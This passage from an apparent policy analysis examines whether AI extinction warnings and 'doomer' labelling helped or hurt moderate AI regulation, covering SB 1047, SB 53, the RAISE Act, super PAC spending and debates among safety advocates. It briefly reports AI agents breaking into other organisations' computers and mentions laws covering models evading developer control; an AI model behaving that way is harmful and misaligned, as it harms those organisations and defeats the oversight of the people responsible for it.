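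European worry about growth fits the timing better. In September 2024, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the European Commission that regulation was especially hard on young technology companies. During the week of the Paris summit, the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. The Commission had proposed it in September 2022, before the extinction warnings and for reasons unrelated to them, so European officials were evidently retreating from rules about ordinary harms as well.

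Companies had pushed for lighter regulation throughout, and some of them got it in Paris. After the summit, Michael Richards of the US Chamber of Commerce, America's largest business lobby, called Vance's remarks a "much-needed paradigm shift", but his approval doesn't show that business caused the change. Mistral and Meta had joined the testing session at Bletchley, so governments could get these companies to cooperate when they asked. Lobbying probably mattered more in 2025 because politicians in Paris and Washington now wanted much the same things as the lobbyists.

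### Renaming the safety institutes

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. MacCarthy's explanation amounts to assimilation. The institute mostly tested for practical dangers such as help with biological weapons, but its name led many people to associate it with extinction. He thinks the government changed the name to show the public what the institute really did.

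That is plausible, but ministers didn't say it. They said the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This suggests they were at least as worried about a different association, between safety and "woke AI", which some people in the industry had feared. American complaints about censorship would have made that association a problem for a government that wanted to work with the Trump administration.

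The American case is clearer. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He did not mention exaggerated fears of extinction.

Moderates who cared more about testing than about what the two bodies were called lost fairly little, because both kept testing advanced models. The British institute also continued to study loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control.

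### Would the turn have happened anyway?

If nobody had warned of extinction in 2023, Trump would probably still have won the election, and his party would still have opposed regulation of technology companies. Draghi would still have worried about European growth, and Macron would still have wanted investors for French AI. A summit much like the one in Paris could easily have taken place.

The Bletchley summit seems to have depended more on extinction warnings than the turn to Paris did. Without them, Sunak might never have called a meeting about AI safety or set up an institute to test models, and sixteen companies might not have made their promises in Seoul. Some progress on safety survived the turn. RUSI noted after Paris that drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contained promising rules on managing severe risks, and the final code, published in July 2025, kept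 a chapter on them.

Even if the warnings caused part of the fall, moderates still had more of what they wanted in 2025 than at the start of 2023. Supporters of the backlash theory would need to show that a different approach could have achieved even more. A campaign focused only on cyberattacks and biological weapons might have started more slowly but won measures that lasted longer. Britain's choice to keep the tests and change the name gives that idea some support, but no government tried such a campaign first, so there is no case for comparison.

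## How do opponents tie moderate bills to extreme predictions?

Opponents of moderate AI bills often point out that some of their backers expect AI to kill everyone. One major bill failed after such attacks and others became law despite them, so the tactic probably doesn't decide the outcome on its own. The tactic may still have helped weaken the laws that passed.

Simpson and colleagues did not tell participants in their experiments that the radical and moderate groups were connected. They expected that if opponents convinced the public, rightly or wrongly, that the groups were the same or closely allied, the moderates' gain would shrink and might even become a loss.

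They left this prediction to future research. Dasch and colleagues' American experiment weakly supports it, because the two groups there had split from one organisation and the gain was smaller. For AI, the best evidence comes from a few state bills.

### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as expensive modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety plan, publish a redacted copy of it, and be able to shut the model down. From 2026, the developer also had to hire an independent auditor every year. It had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could sue.

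The strictest rule prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, which the bill defined as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime for a person
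- other harms of comparable severity.

The definition doesn't mention extinction. A model that escaped human control could fall under the third item, but $500 million of damage is far less severe than human extinction. SB 1047 was therefore still a moderate proposal, though its release rule made it much stronger than a transparency law.

### From a p(doom) to a bill

Daniel Jeffries, who runs the AI startup Kentaurus AI, used one person's very high estimate of AI doom to argue against SB 1047, a bill that would require audits. In a 2024 post on X, he warned that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had a p(doom) of 80%. The center's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. Jeffries called Hendrycks charming but "incredibly dangerous" and accused him of deliberately misrepresenting what the bill would do to open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

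Other opponents pointed to the bill's supporters without citing a doom estimate. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Garry Tan, head of the startup investor Y Combinator, answered a list of supporting organisations with "EA just doing EA things". EA stands for effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about extinction from AI. According to Semafor's *The brewing storm over California's AI bill*, LeCun tweeted "Pause AI … legislation", a joke about the 2023 pause letter, though SB 1047 didn't ask for a pause. The libertarian magazine Reason linked the bill to doomsday fears more bluntly in the headline *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, published by From the New World, blamed "Doomer billionaires".

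Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made a politer version of the argument in an August 2024 letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She found the bill "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and thought it neglected already observable harms such as misinformation and discrimination. She also argued that the science of testing AI was too immature to support legal duties. Her version was probably more useful to a hesitant politician than the word "doomer", because it criticised the evidence rather than the people.

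Four days later, Wiener (2024) complained in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that opponents kept dismissing the bill's supporters as "doomers" with "science fiction" fears. He wrote that such dangers were not the bill's focus, whatever people thought of them, and cited engineered pathogens and cyberattacks on the power grid instead. He also listed nine other AI bills before the legislature, on subjects such as deepfakes and discrimination.

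Not all of Wiener's allies drew that line. Alexander's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, published on Astral Codex Ten after the fight, describes the bill as a way to reduce the risk of "AI-caused existential catastrophes". If supporters described the bill this way, opponents had little need to invent a link between it and extreme predictions.

The label was only one of many attacks on the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead in technology. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists several claims as false, including some about perjury and which developers the bill would cover. Lofgren feared that a "kill switch" would discourage entrepreneurs from building on other companies' models. Wiener replied that developers would only have to be able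 to shut down models still in their possession.

### Is the link fair?

Opponents can reply that they are only reporting who is behind a bill. In *California's Controversial AI Bill*, an article for the media company Pirate Wires, Friedman notes that the Center for AI Safety believes AI could cause extinction and had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruist causes. She also sees a possible conflict of interest because Hendrycks had co-founded a company that sells AI safety compliance, though he later gave up his stake. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* claims that Hendrycks and his organisation drafted the bill "in all but name".

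Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, did back both a pause and supporters of a moderate bill. Some of the organisations on the list that Tan mocked had received money from him, and he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The case against the Center for AI Safety is weaker, since its extinction statement didn't call for a halt.

Shared funding is a fair thing for voters to know about, because it may show what a bill's supporters want next. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *In Support of SB 1047* that he could make sense of the technology leaders' opposition only if they saw the bill as a "stalking horse". On this view, the bill's contents hardly matter, because people who fear a catastrophe will use any success to go after the whole industry. Aaronson answered that the same argument would rule out every AI regulation.

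His answer isn't quite right, since the worry is more reasonable about a bill from someone with a p(doom) of 80% than about a ban on deepfake pornography. But the worry is about later bills, which legislators could reject. We can't judge from a donor's beliefs whether annual audits would make powerful models safer, just as we can't judge from a16z's investments in AI companies whether it was wrong about innovation.

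### Newsom's veto

The California legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, after months of these attacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom gave three main reasons:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. This could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous.
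- It ignored how people use a system, such as whether it makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and so applied strict standards even to basic functions.
- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Newsom's veto message doesn't mention doomers or extinction. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. His point about small models implies that the bill covered too little, which is nearly the opposite of accusing Wiener of exaggerating the danger.

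The demand for evidence is closer to what opponents had argued. Lofgren had written that she supported rules to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and the same seven words appear in the veto message. They may be a stock phrase. But Newsom had also contrasted demonstrable risks with hypothetical ones at a technology conference twelve days before the veto. If the attacks on extinction fears influenced him, it was probably Lofgren's milder version that did.

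We can't learn much from the absence of the word "doomer" in Newsom's message, because a governor would hardly use that insult in an official document. Politicians also don't always give their real reasons. Large technology companies, investors and prominent Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi all opposed the bill, and any of them could have influenced Newsom more than the arguments he listed.

### The bills that became law

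Exactly one year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. In the meantime, experts Newsom had appointed published a report recommending more transparency and incident reporting. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had opposed SB 1047, was one of their leaders.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The changes removed a rule against releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. By August 2026, Illinois had also enacted an AI safety bill, SB 315.

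| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
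| New oversight body | Board of Frontier Models | None | Office in the Department of Financial Services |

In SB 53, Wiener dropped the parts of SB 1047 that would have cost developers most but kept the subject of catastrophe. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, so the law Newsom signed covers loss of control more explicitly than the bill he vetoed. If SB 1047 had failed because of its association with extinction, Wiener would have had good reason to leave such language out of SB 53.

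The supporters also changed between SB 1047 and SB 53. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California, backed both bills, but the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety was not among SB 53's sponsors. Anthropic had given the amended SB 1047 only cautious support, but it endorsed SB 53 outright. The California State Senate press release on SB 53's passage included arguments that someone with a p(doom) of zero could accept. In it, the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, praised guardrails that "supercharge" innovation, and the head of an AI startup compared the bill to the transparency that had made self-driving cars safer.

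### Two versions of the charge

Opponents kept using the "doomer" label after the bills became milder. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote in August 2025 that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong, because no company had raced far ahead of the others towards superintelligence. In October, about two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation.

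Sacks was making two different accusations. A doomer sincerely expects a disaster, but a company that spreads fear to capture its regulators may not believe its own warnings. The investor Marc Andreessen, who advised Trump's transition team after the 2024 election, had made both accusations in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He compared campaigners against AI risk to the supporters of Prohibition, who included Baptists who believed alcohol was evil and bootleggers who profited from the ban. Vance made the bootlegger accusation in Paris when he questioned why big companies ask for safety rules.

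With both versions available, opponents can easily dismiss almost any supporter of a bill. They can cast Hendrycks as the Baptist and Amodei as the bootlegger, and someone who asks for audits but has neither a high p(doom) nor an AI company as a dupe of one of them. The word "doomer" is also now only loosely tied to anyone's estimate. Texas Public Radio describes "AI Doomers" as a derisive name that other factions give to effective altruists in general. An effective altruist who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could therefore get the same label as Yudkowsky.

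This weakens the case that lower estimates would protect moderates from such attacks, because lower estimates will not stop opponents who label people doomers based on their associates.

### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

In August 2025, opponents of strict AI regulation launched Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million in initial funding. A super PAC can spend unlimited money on American elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The group's backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the group had become involved in nearly 30 races by June 2026.

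Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the group spent $8 million against him, while super PACs that favour AI safety rules, including one backed by Anthropic, spent $19 million to help him.

The group's most widely reported advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with contracts for immigration enforcement, although he said he had left over that work. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* lists Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale among the super PAC's donors. These advertisements were not about AI doom, and it isn't clear whether any of the others mentioned extinction.

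Leading the Future could easily afford to test which messages worked on Democratic voters in Manhattan, and it chose immigration as its theme. Calling Bores a doomer might have done little, because few people vote on AI. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues.

Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher led by 39% to 35%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). The loss doesn't show that the advertisements worked, because most observers had expected Lasher to win and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had given $10 million to support him. Together with the $8 million spent against Bores, that made $18 million on Lasher's side, close to the $19 million that the safety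 groups spent.

Lasher then promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores. The industry's supporters had spent $8 million opposing Bores and would probably end up with a congressman who agreed with him about AI.

The super PAC may have cared more about frightening other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a warning to legislators against pushing for AI rules without the industry's input. In his concession speech, Bores said powerful people had "wanted to make me an example". Axios doubts that future candidates will avoid AI safety as a result. Any such effect would be hard to detect, because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to write.

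### Did the linking work?

Little evidence suggests that opponents stopped bills by tying them to extreme predictions. The California legislature heard the accusations against SB 1047 for months and passed it anyway. Newsom vetoed it but gave other reasons, and within a year he had signed a bill by the same author on the same subject. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about four months after Leading the Future started running.

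Comparing SB 1047 with SB 53 is useful because the state, author and governor were the same, but much else changed between September 2024 and September 2025. SB 53 required less, Anthropic endorsed it, a group of experts had supplied the evidence Newsom wanted, and the Center for AI Safety was no longer a sponsor. President Trump had also revoked the federal requirement that developers share safety test results, which gave California a stronger reason to act. One veto and three laws are too few cases to show how much each change contributed to the different outcome.

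The effect of money is also hard to separate from that of other factors. The largest known spending came after the veto of SB 1047, so it can't explain why that bill failed, and it didn't prevent the later laws. It could have encouraged Hochul to weaken the RAISE Act, but she would have had reason to copy California even without pressure, since companies prefer similar rules in both states.

The content of the later bills may be the best single explanation for why they became law, but the "doomer" label could still have influenced that content. If Wiener left audits out of SB 53 because "doomer" attacks had made strict rules look fanatical, then the label changed the bill even though it passed. That would be a loss for moderates who want audits.

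Wiener's changes count somewhat against this explanation, because ordinary business objections account for them better than embarrassment about extinction does. He dropped audits, shutdown duties and the ban on risky releases, which developers and investors had attacked on practical grounds such as cost, legal liability and harm to open-source models. The language about loss of control was much closer to the opponents' caricature of the bill as science fiction, yet SB 53 contains more of it.

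A survey could test the link more directly. Researchers could describe the same audit bill to two groups of voters and tell only one of them that a sponsor's director has a p(doom) of 80%. They could tell a third group about the director's estimate and also that investors in AI companies are funding the campaign against the bill, since voters in a real campaign are likely to hear about both.

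## Do moderates gain by distancing themselves from high estimates?

Moderates who publicly reject very high estimates of AI doom may win over people who would otherwise confuse them with those who hold such estimates, but nobody appears to have measured this for AI. The best evidence comes from the Austrian experiment in which moderate climate activists gained support by distancing themselves from radical ones. Researchers use the term "dissociation" for a faction publicly distancing itself from another faction of the same movement.

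Distancing should strengthen contrast, because it shows listeners that there are two groups to compare. It should also weaken assimilation, since listeners who have heard an auditor reject a 95% estimate have less reason to hold it against her. In the earlier invented example, someone else gave a 95% estimate, and a quarter of the people who distrusted that speaker came to distrust the auditor too, so she lost the trust of 5% of her audience. If she disowned the estimate and that quarter fell to an eighth, she would lose the trust of only 2.5%.

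But that example assumes the whole audience has already heard the estimate. If only half of them had, she would lose 2.5% by keeping quiet. She would lose the same amount by disowning the estimate in front of everyone, because she would be introducing it to the other half. Dissociation therefore makes most sense when the radicals are already famous, or when opponents are sure to bring them up.

Listeners may also not believe a moderate who disowns high estimates, especially one who used to sound like a radical. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* compares a call by Altman, the head of OpenAI, to "de-escalate the rhetoric" with his record. In 2015, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in 2023 he signed the extinction statement.

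Moderates who convincingly distance themselves from high estimates can still harm their own cause. They can divide people who would otherwise work for the same bill, and when they call other people fanatics, they repeat what opponents already say about the whole movement.

### Amodei on "doomerism"

The most prominent case is an essay Dario Amodei published on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

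In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei urges people to avoid "doomerism", by which he means the belief that doom is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about risk. He writes that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, often through sensationalist social media accounts, and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. In his view, this made a backlash inevitable and left the issue polarised and gridlocked.

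Amodei describes a negative radical flank effect. The Paris summit is only limited evidence for his account, because the French hosts and the Trump administration had other reasons to turn away from safety.

Four months earlier, Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. That estimate is consistent with the essay. He denies that theory alone shows AI will inevitably, or even probably, turn against people, and a 25% chance doesn't make an outcome probable. He accepts a milder version of the pessimists' argument, that AI models already behave in strange ways their makers didn't intend, and that in more capable models some of that behaviour could be both persistent and destructive.

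On policy, Amodei wants to start with transparency laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act and add stricter rules if evidence of danger emerges. He calls stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would continue. But he says stronger evidence could justify much more significant action. Eight months later, in "We Must Pace the Frontier", he asked for a slower pace.

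Amodei's essay annoyed people who are more worried than he is. Safety advocate Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed much of it in *On The Adolescence of Technology* but called "doomerism" a slur. He blamed the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by economic interests, and partly on people who decided the warnings were overblown because nothing terrible had happened yet. Both causes could be real, and Amodei's explanation could also be partly right.

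Mowshowitz also distances himself from parts of the movement. He considers the 2023 pause letter a mistake and says he told people so at the time. But he names what he disagrees with, whereas Amodei refers only to "voices". Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes, complained that this lets Amodei paint his critics as crazy without specifying which ones he means. Readers also can't tell whether the least sensible voices include the Center for AI Safety, whose extinction statement Amodei signed in 2023, so criticism this vague may leave an auditor under as much suspicion as before.

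Amodei says the pessimists' argument assumes that an AI would pursue a single narrow goal. Yudkowsky replied that the number of goals doesn't matter, because a superintelligence that wanted paperclips and staples would be as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips.

The essay did produce contrast in at least one place. Mowshowitz links to a social media summary, viewed about three million times, that presented Amodei as the reasonable man between two extremes. We don't know whether it made any viewers more supportive of transparency laws.

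### Three motives

People distance themselves from high estimates for different reasons, even when they use the same words. Some sincerely think the risk is lower. Others may accept a high estimate but doubt that a halt could work. Still others may be protecting their reputation, such as a researcher who wants to keep her access to officials or a company that wants to reassure its customers.

One way to tell these motives apart is to ask what would change the person's position. Someone with a sincere lower estimate should respond to new evidence about AI, and someone who doubts that a halt would work should respond to new evidence about what governments can enforce. Someone protecting a reputation will change position when respectable opinion changes.

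Amodei has given reasons of the first two kinds. On the third, he says that Anthropic took the same cautious line whether or not AI risk was a popular subject. His company still has an obvious interest in seeming worried enough to be trustworthy and calm enough to do business with. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) concluded that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". But a sincere belief can also be good for business, so outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive contributes.

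Reviews of Yudkowsky and Soares's book show the first two motives more clearly. William MacAskill, a philosopher who also takes the danger of an AI takeover seriously, found the book disappointing when it came out in September 2025. He thought it relied too heavily on an analogy with evolution, and he disagreed with its proposal for a global ban.

Buck Shlegeris's warmer response shows that a moderate can reject an extreme conclusion without treating the people who hold it as cranks. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. He called the book's first two parts the best explanation for a general audience of why AI might end up with the wrong goals. He thought the last part was bad and was not persuaded that everyone would die, but he hoped more people would read it.

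### Shlegeris, Yudkowsky and the word "radical"

Shlegeris had explained his position a month earlier, in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025). He uses "radicals" for people who advocate costly restrictions on AI, such as MIRI and PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt. His "moderates" look for cheap safety measures that AI companies might adopt. The terms describe what people propose, so a moderate in his sense could have a very high p(doom).

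Shlegeris argues that moderate work keeps him intellectually honest because he spends much of his time trying to persuade AI company staff, who know the subject well and notice weak arguments. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know less and whose attention is hard to get, and he thinks this makes many radicals careless. He doesn't consider this a strong reason to think the moderates' strategy is right, and he is excited about many radical projects. He says he does moderate work because he is better suited to it and disagrees with radicals about the risks and the remedies.

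Readers pointed out that moderates who spend years on friendly terms with AI company staff may find it hard to conclude that those companies are doing harm. Protecting these relationships also limits what moderates can say in public. Shlegeris agreed that this is a real constraint, but said he can speak more freely in private. One reader replied that when criticism is private, people who might disagree with it can't correct it.

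Yudkowsky answered by attacking the moderates' record. He asked how people at Open Philanthropy had come to believe a forecast of human-level AI around 2050 and a report by Joe Carlsmith that estimated a 5% risk of catastrophe. In his view, people become "moderates" because they are drawn to beliefs that sound moderate, even though how a belief sounds has no bearing on whether it is true.

Carlsmith's 2021 report reached its figure by multiplying six probabilities, each of which assumes that the previous steps have happened:

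0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The first is the chance that dangerous AI becomes feasible by 2070. Yudkowsky mocked the second, 80%, as the chance that anyone would even try to build AI that pursues goals. Another reader pointed out that Carlsmith's figure was for *strong incentives* to build a more specific and more powerful kind of system. Even raising it to 100% would only increase the total to about 6.4%.

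Yudkowsky's broader objection is that multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to produce a low estimate. Six steps at 90% each come to only 53%. This is a fair warning about the method, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. But two reports are too few to show that moderates in general reason badly. Shlegeris replied that his argument didn't apply to 2020, because hardly anyone was pressing AI companies for specific safety measures then.

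Another reader distinguished moderate beliefs from moderate strategies, observing that Yudkowsky had criticised the first while Shlegeris was defending the second. Similarly, a moderate can distance herself from calls for a halt without commenting on anyone's p(doom), and may then offend fewer allies.

Several people disliked the word "radical". One thought it implies that the person it describes has overestimated the risk, since few people would call it radical to stop AI if everyone agreed it was about to kill them. Others suggested using pairs such as "marginalists" and "reformers", or "reformers" and "revolutionaries", instead. In a separate discussion, someone who wants AI development stopped said that he and the heads of the leading AI companies agree about the size of the risk, and that the radical position is to go ahead regardless. Under Haines's definition, the audience determines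 which position is radical.

### Soares's case for candour

Nate Soares recommends almost the opposite of dissociation. In MIRI's 2025 post *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he urges people to say what they actually believe about AI, loudly and often, even if they work in policy. He argues that listeners pick up on social cues, so they will treat the idea that AI will kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if she presents it as an obvious and serious threat.

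Soares also thinks hedging makes people suspicious. An advocate who fears extinction but talks only about smaller dangers may seem to be hiding something. He suspects that many of his colleagues mistake their own discomfort at saying something unusual for evidence that listeners would react badly.

One defence of this view is that if two experts like Amodei and Soares argue in front of a politician about whether the risk is 25% or 90%, she may remember only that the experts are uncertain. The experts might do better to begin with their shared belief that AI companies are taking an extraordinary risk. If so, a moderate who opens by attacking the higher number gives up her best point.

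Some readers doubted that the problem is common, and one didn't know anybody who sounds unsure in front of elected officials for the reason Soares gives. Soares relies mostly on his own experience, though ControlAI got 125 British parliamentarians to sign an extinction warning, which fits his claim. The surveys in which extinction came last among the messages don't refute his claim, because participants read the messages and never heard a speaker who could sound ashamed or confident.

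Following Soares's advice also doesn't require a high estimate. Someone who sincerely puts the risk at 10% would follow it by saying so without embarrassment and adding that she thinks Soares is wrong. Moderates can therefore be candid and still distance themselves from high estimates, as long as they really disagree with them.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

Advocates of stronger limits also distance themselves from moderates. In October 2025, while the White House was accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering, the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira attacked the company for building AI. Albergotti quotes him as saying that this "makes it okay for anybody to build AI".

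A much larger group made a similar complaint on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, they accuse the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety published the statement, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* (2026), which sets out the charges in more detail:

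- In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if its safety measures were inadequate.
- It told investors that each version of its Claude model can help build the next, which it described as a "virtuous cycle" and a possible competitive advantage.
- According to the Center for AI Safety, it tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

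In The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), Max Tegmark accused Anthropic's leaders of warning in public that self-improving AI could cause extinction while being "pedal to the metal" in private. Anthropic did not immediately respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

The roughly 90 people listed on the statement's website have widely differing views on p(doom). They include Soares, Yampolskiy and the leaders of PauseAI and ControlAI, but also Steven Pinker, who ridicules predictions of doom, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed AI up. The statement contains no probability and no call for audits or a halt. It shows that these people distrust one company, but not what they want governments to do.

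The signatories even disagree about what is wrong with Anthropic's lobbying, which the statement calls "self-serving". *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Verdon fears the company will use regulation to impose safety requirements on its competitors. The Center for AI Safety complains that Anthropic tried to weaken the rules.

This could help or hurt moderate proposals. Opponents of regulation had already accused Anthropic of capturing its regulators, and they can now quote safety advocates who seem to agree. Anthropic supported both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so the accusation might discredit those laws too. But the statement is also good evidence that the Center for AI Safety and ControlAI are not fronts for Anthropic, which could make their support for regulation more credible.

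Distancing failed to persuade at least one hostile writer. In an article on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the newsletter Dossier called Anthropic "the most doomery company in the industry" and described its critics as a second faction of "doomers". By then, Amodei had criticised doomerism and the supposed doomers had denounced him. The writer noticed the split but still put both sides under one label because both want more control over AI. Such a committed opponent was unlikely to be persuaded, so this case is weak evidence of how undecided voters would respond.

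Dossier also attributed the statement to a "shutdown faction", which is hard to reconcile with Verdon's signature.

Dan Hendrycks said that numerous AI safety groups privately agreed with the statement but feared losing relationships or future funding if they signed, according to Dellinger. Hendrycks was promoting the statement and did not name the groups, so his claim is hard to check. If he is right, a group's public silence doesn't show that it trusts Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who campaigns for openly available models, agreed that Anthropic seeks power but didn't sign because he found the wording too strong.

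### Has distancing changed anyone's support?

The Austrian result is encouraging for moderates, but it may not carry over to AI. The activists there distanced themselves from other activists in the same climate movement, and many people already object to disruptive protest. A moderate who rejects a 95% estimate is disagreeing about a forecast, and the audience may have no opinion on it. And in a real campaign, an opponent would respond by calling the moderate a "doomer" anyway.

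The timing of American laws also provides little evidence about whether distancing helps moderates. Newsom signed SB 53 and Hochul signed the RAISE Act before Amodei published his essay, so it can't have contributed to those laws. Illinois passed its law afterwards, but by then several AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, which probably concerned legislators more than the essay did.

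Criticising doomerism did not end Anthropic's troubles with the Trump administration. The National reports that in November 2026 the company was still in a legal battle with the White House, which wanted it to remove some restrictions on military use of its models. That dispute is about a different subject, so it is weak evidence that distancing failed.

The survey experiment on p(doom) proposed earlier could easily be extended to test dissociation. After reading the 95% estimate, one group would see the auditor say only that she supports audits. A second group would see her add that she thinks the estimate is too high, and a third would instead see her add that the people who believe it are "quasi-religious". Comparing the second and third groups would show whether contempt gains her more than ordinary disagreement does.

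### Shading an estimate

A moderate who believes the risk is 30% might be tempted to say 10% because it sounds more reasonable. This would be dishonest, and it would also harm other moderates. Suppose half the people who say 10% mean it and the other half privately believe 30%. A listener who knows this should treat a stated 10% as 20% on average, so people who really believe 10% can no longer convey that by saying it. The same problem arises if people exaggerate their estimates to get attention.

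Understating an estimate could also lead to worse policy. If a speaker privately believes the risk is 30% but says 10%, a legislator who accepts his figure might reasonably choose a weaker law than she would have chosen at 30%. The speaker would then have helped to defeat the stronger measures he thinks necessary.

Refusing to give a number is more honest, and it suits people who think such estimates are guesswork. But if only people with high estimates refuse, listeners will learn to take a refusal as a high estimate. Someone who puts the chance of AI doom at 30% can instead say so, explain why she thinks 95% is wrong, and argue that audits are worth having at either probability.

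## Did the extinction warnings of September 2026 help or harm moderate proposals?

The warnings of September 2026 drew far more public attention to AI, and within three weeks six large companies had promised to accept outside checks on their work. Public support for regulation was already high and did not clearly rise or fall. AI agents had also broken into other organisations' computers that summer, so it is hard to say how much the warnings contributed to any of this.

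### From a resignation to an accord

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In posts on X quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Axios, the posts drew over 110 million views within days.

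Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger had replied by the next morning that Coxon was correct. In that reply, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that current models do not threaten extinction and that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence with human goals.

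Hubinger and Coxon are not extreme forecasters by the standards of this debate. Hubinger's estimate is far below Yampolskiy's or Kokotajlo's, and Coxon warned of what AI "could" do. The episode is therefore better evidence about the effect of extinction warnings from insiders than about the effect of a 95% p(doom).

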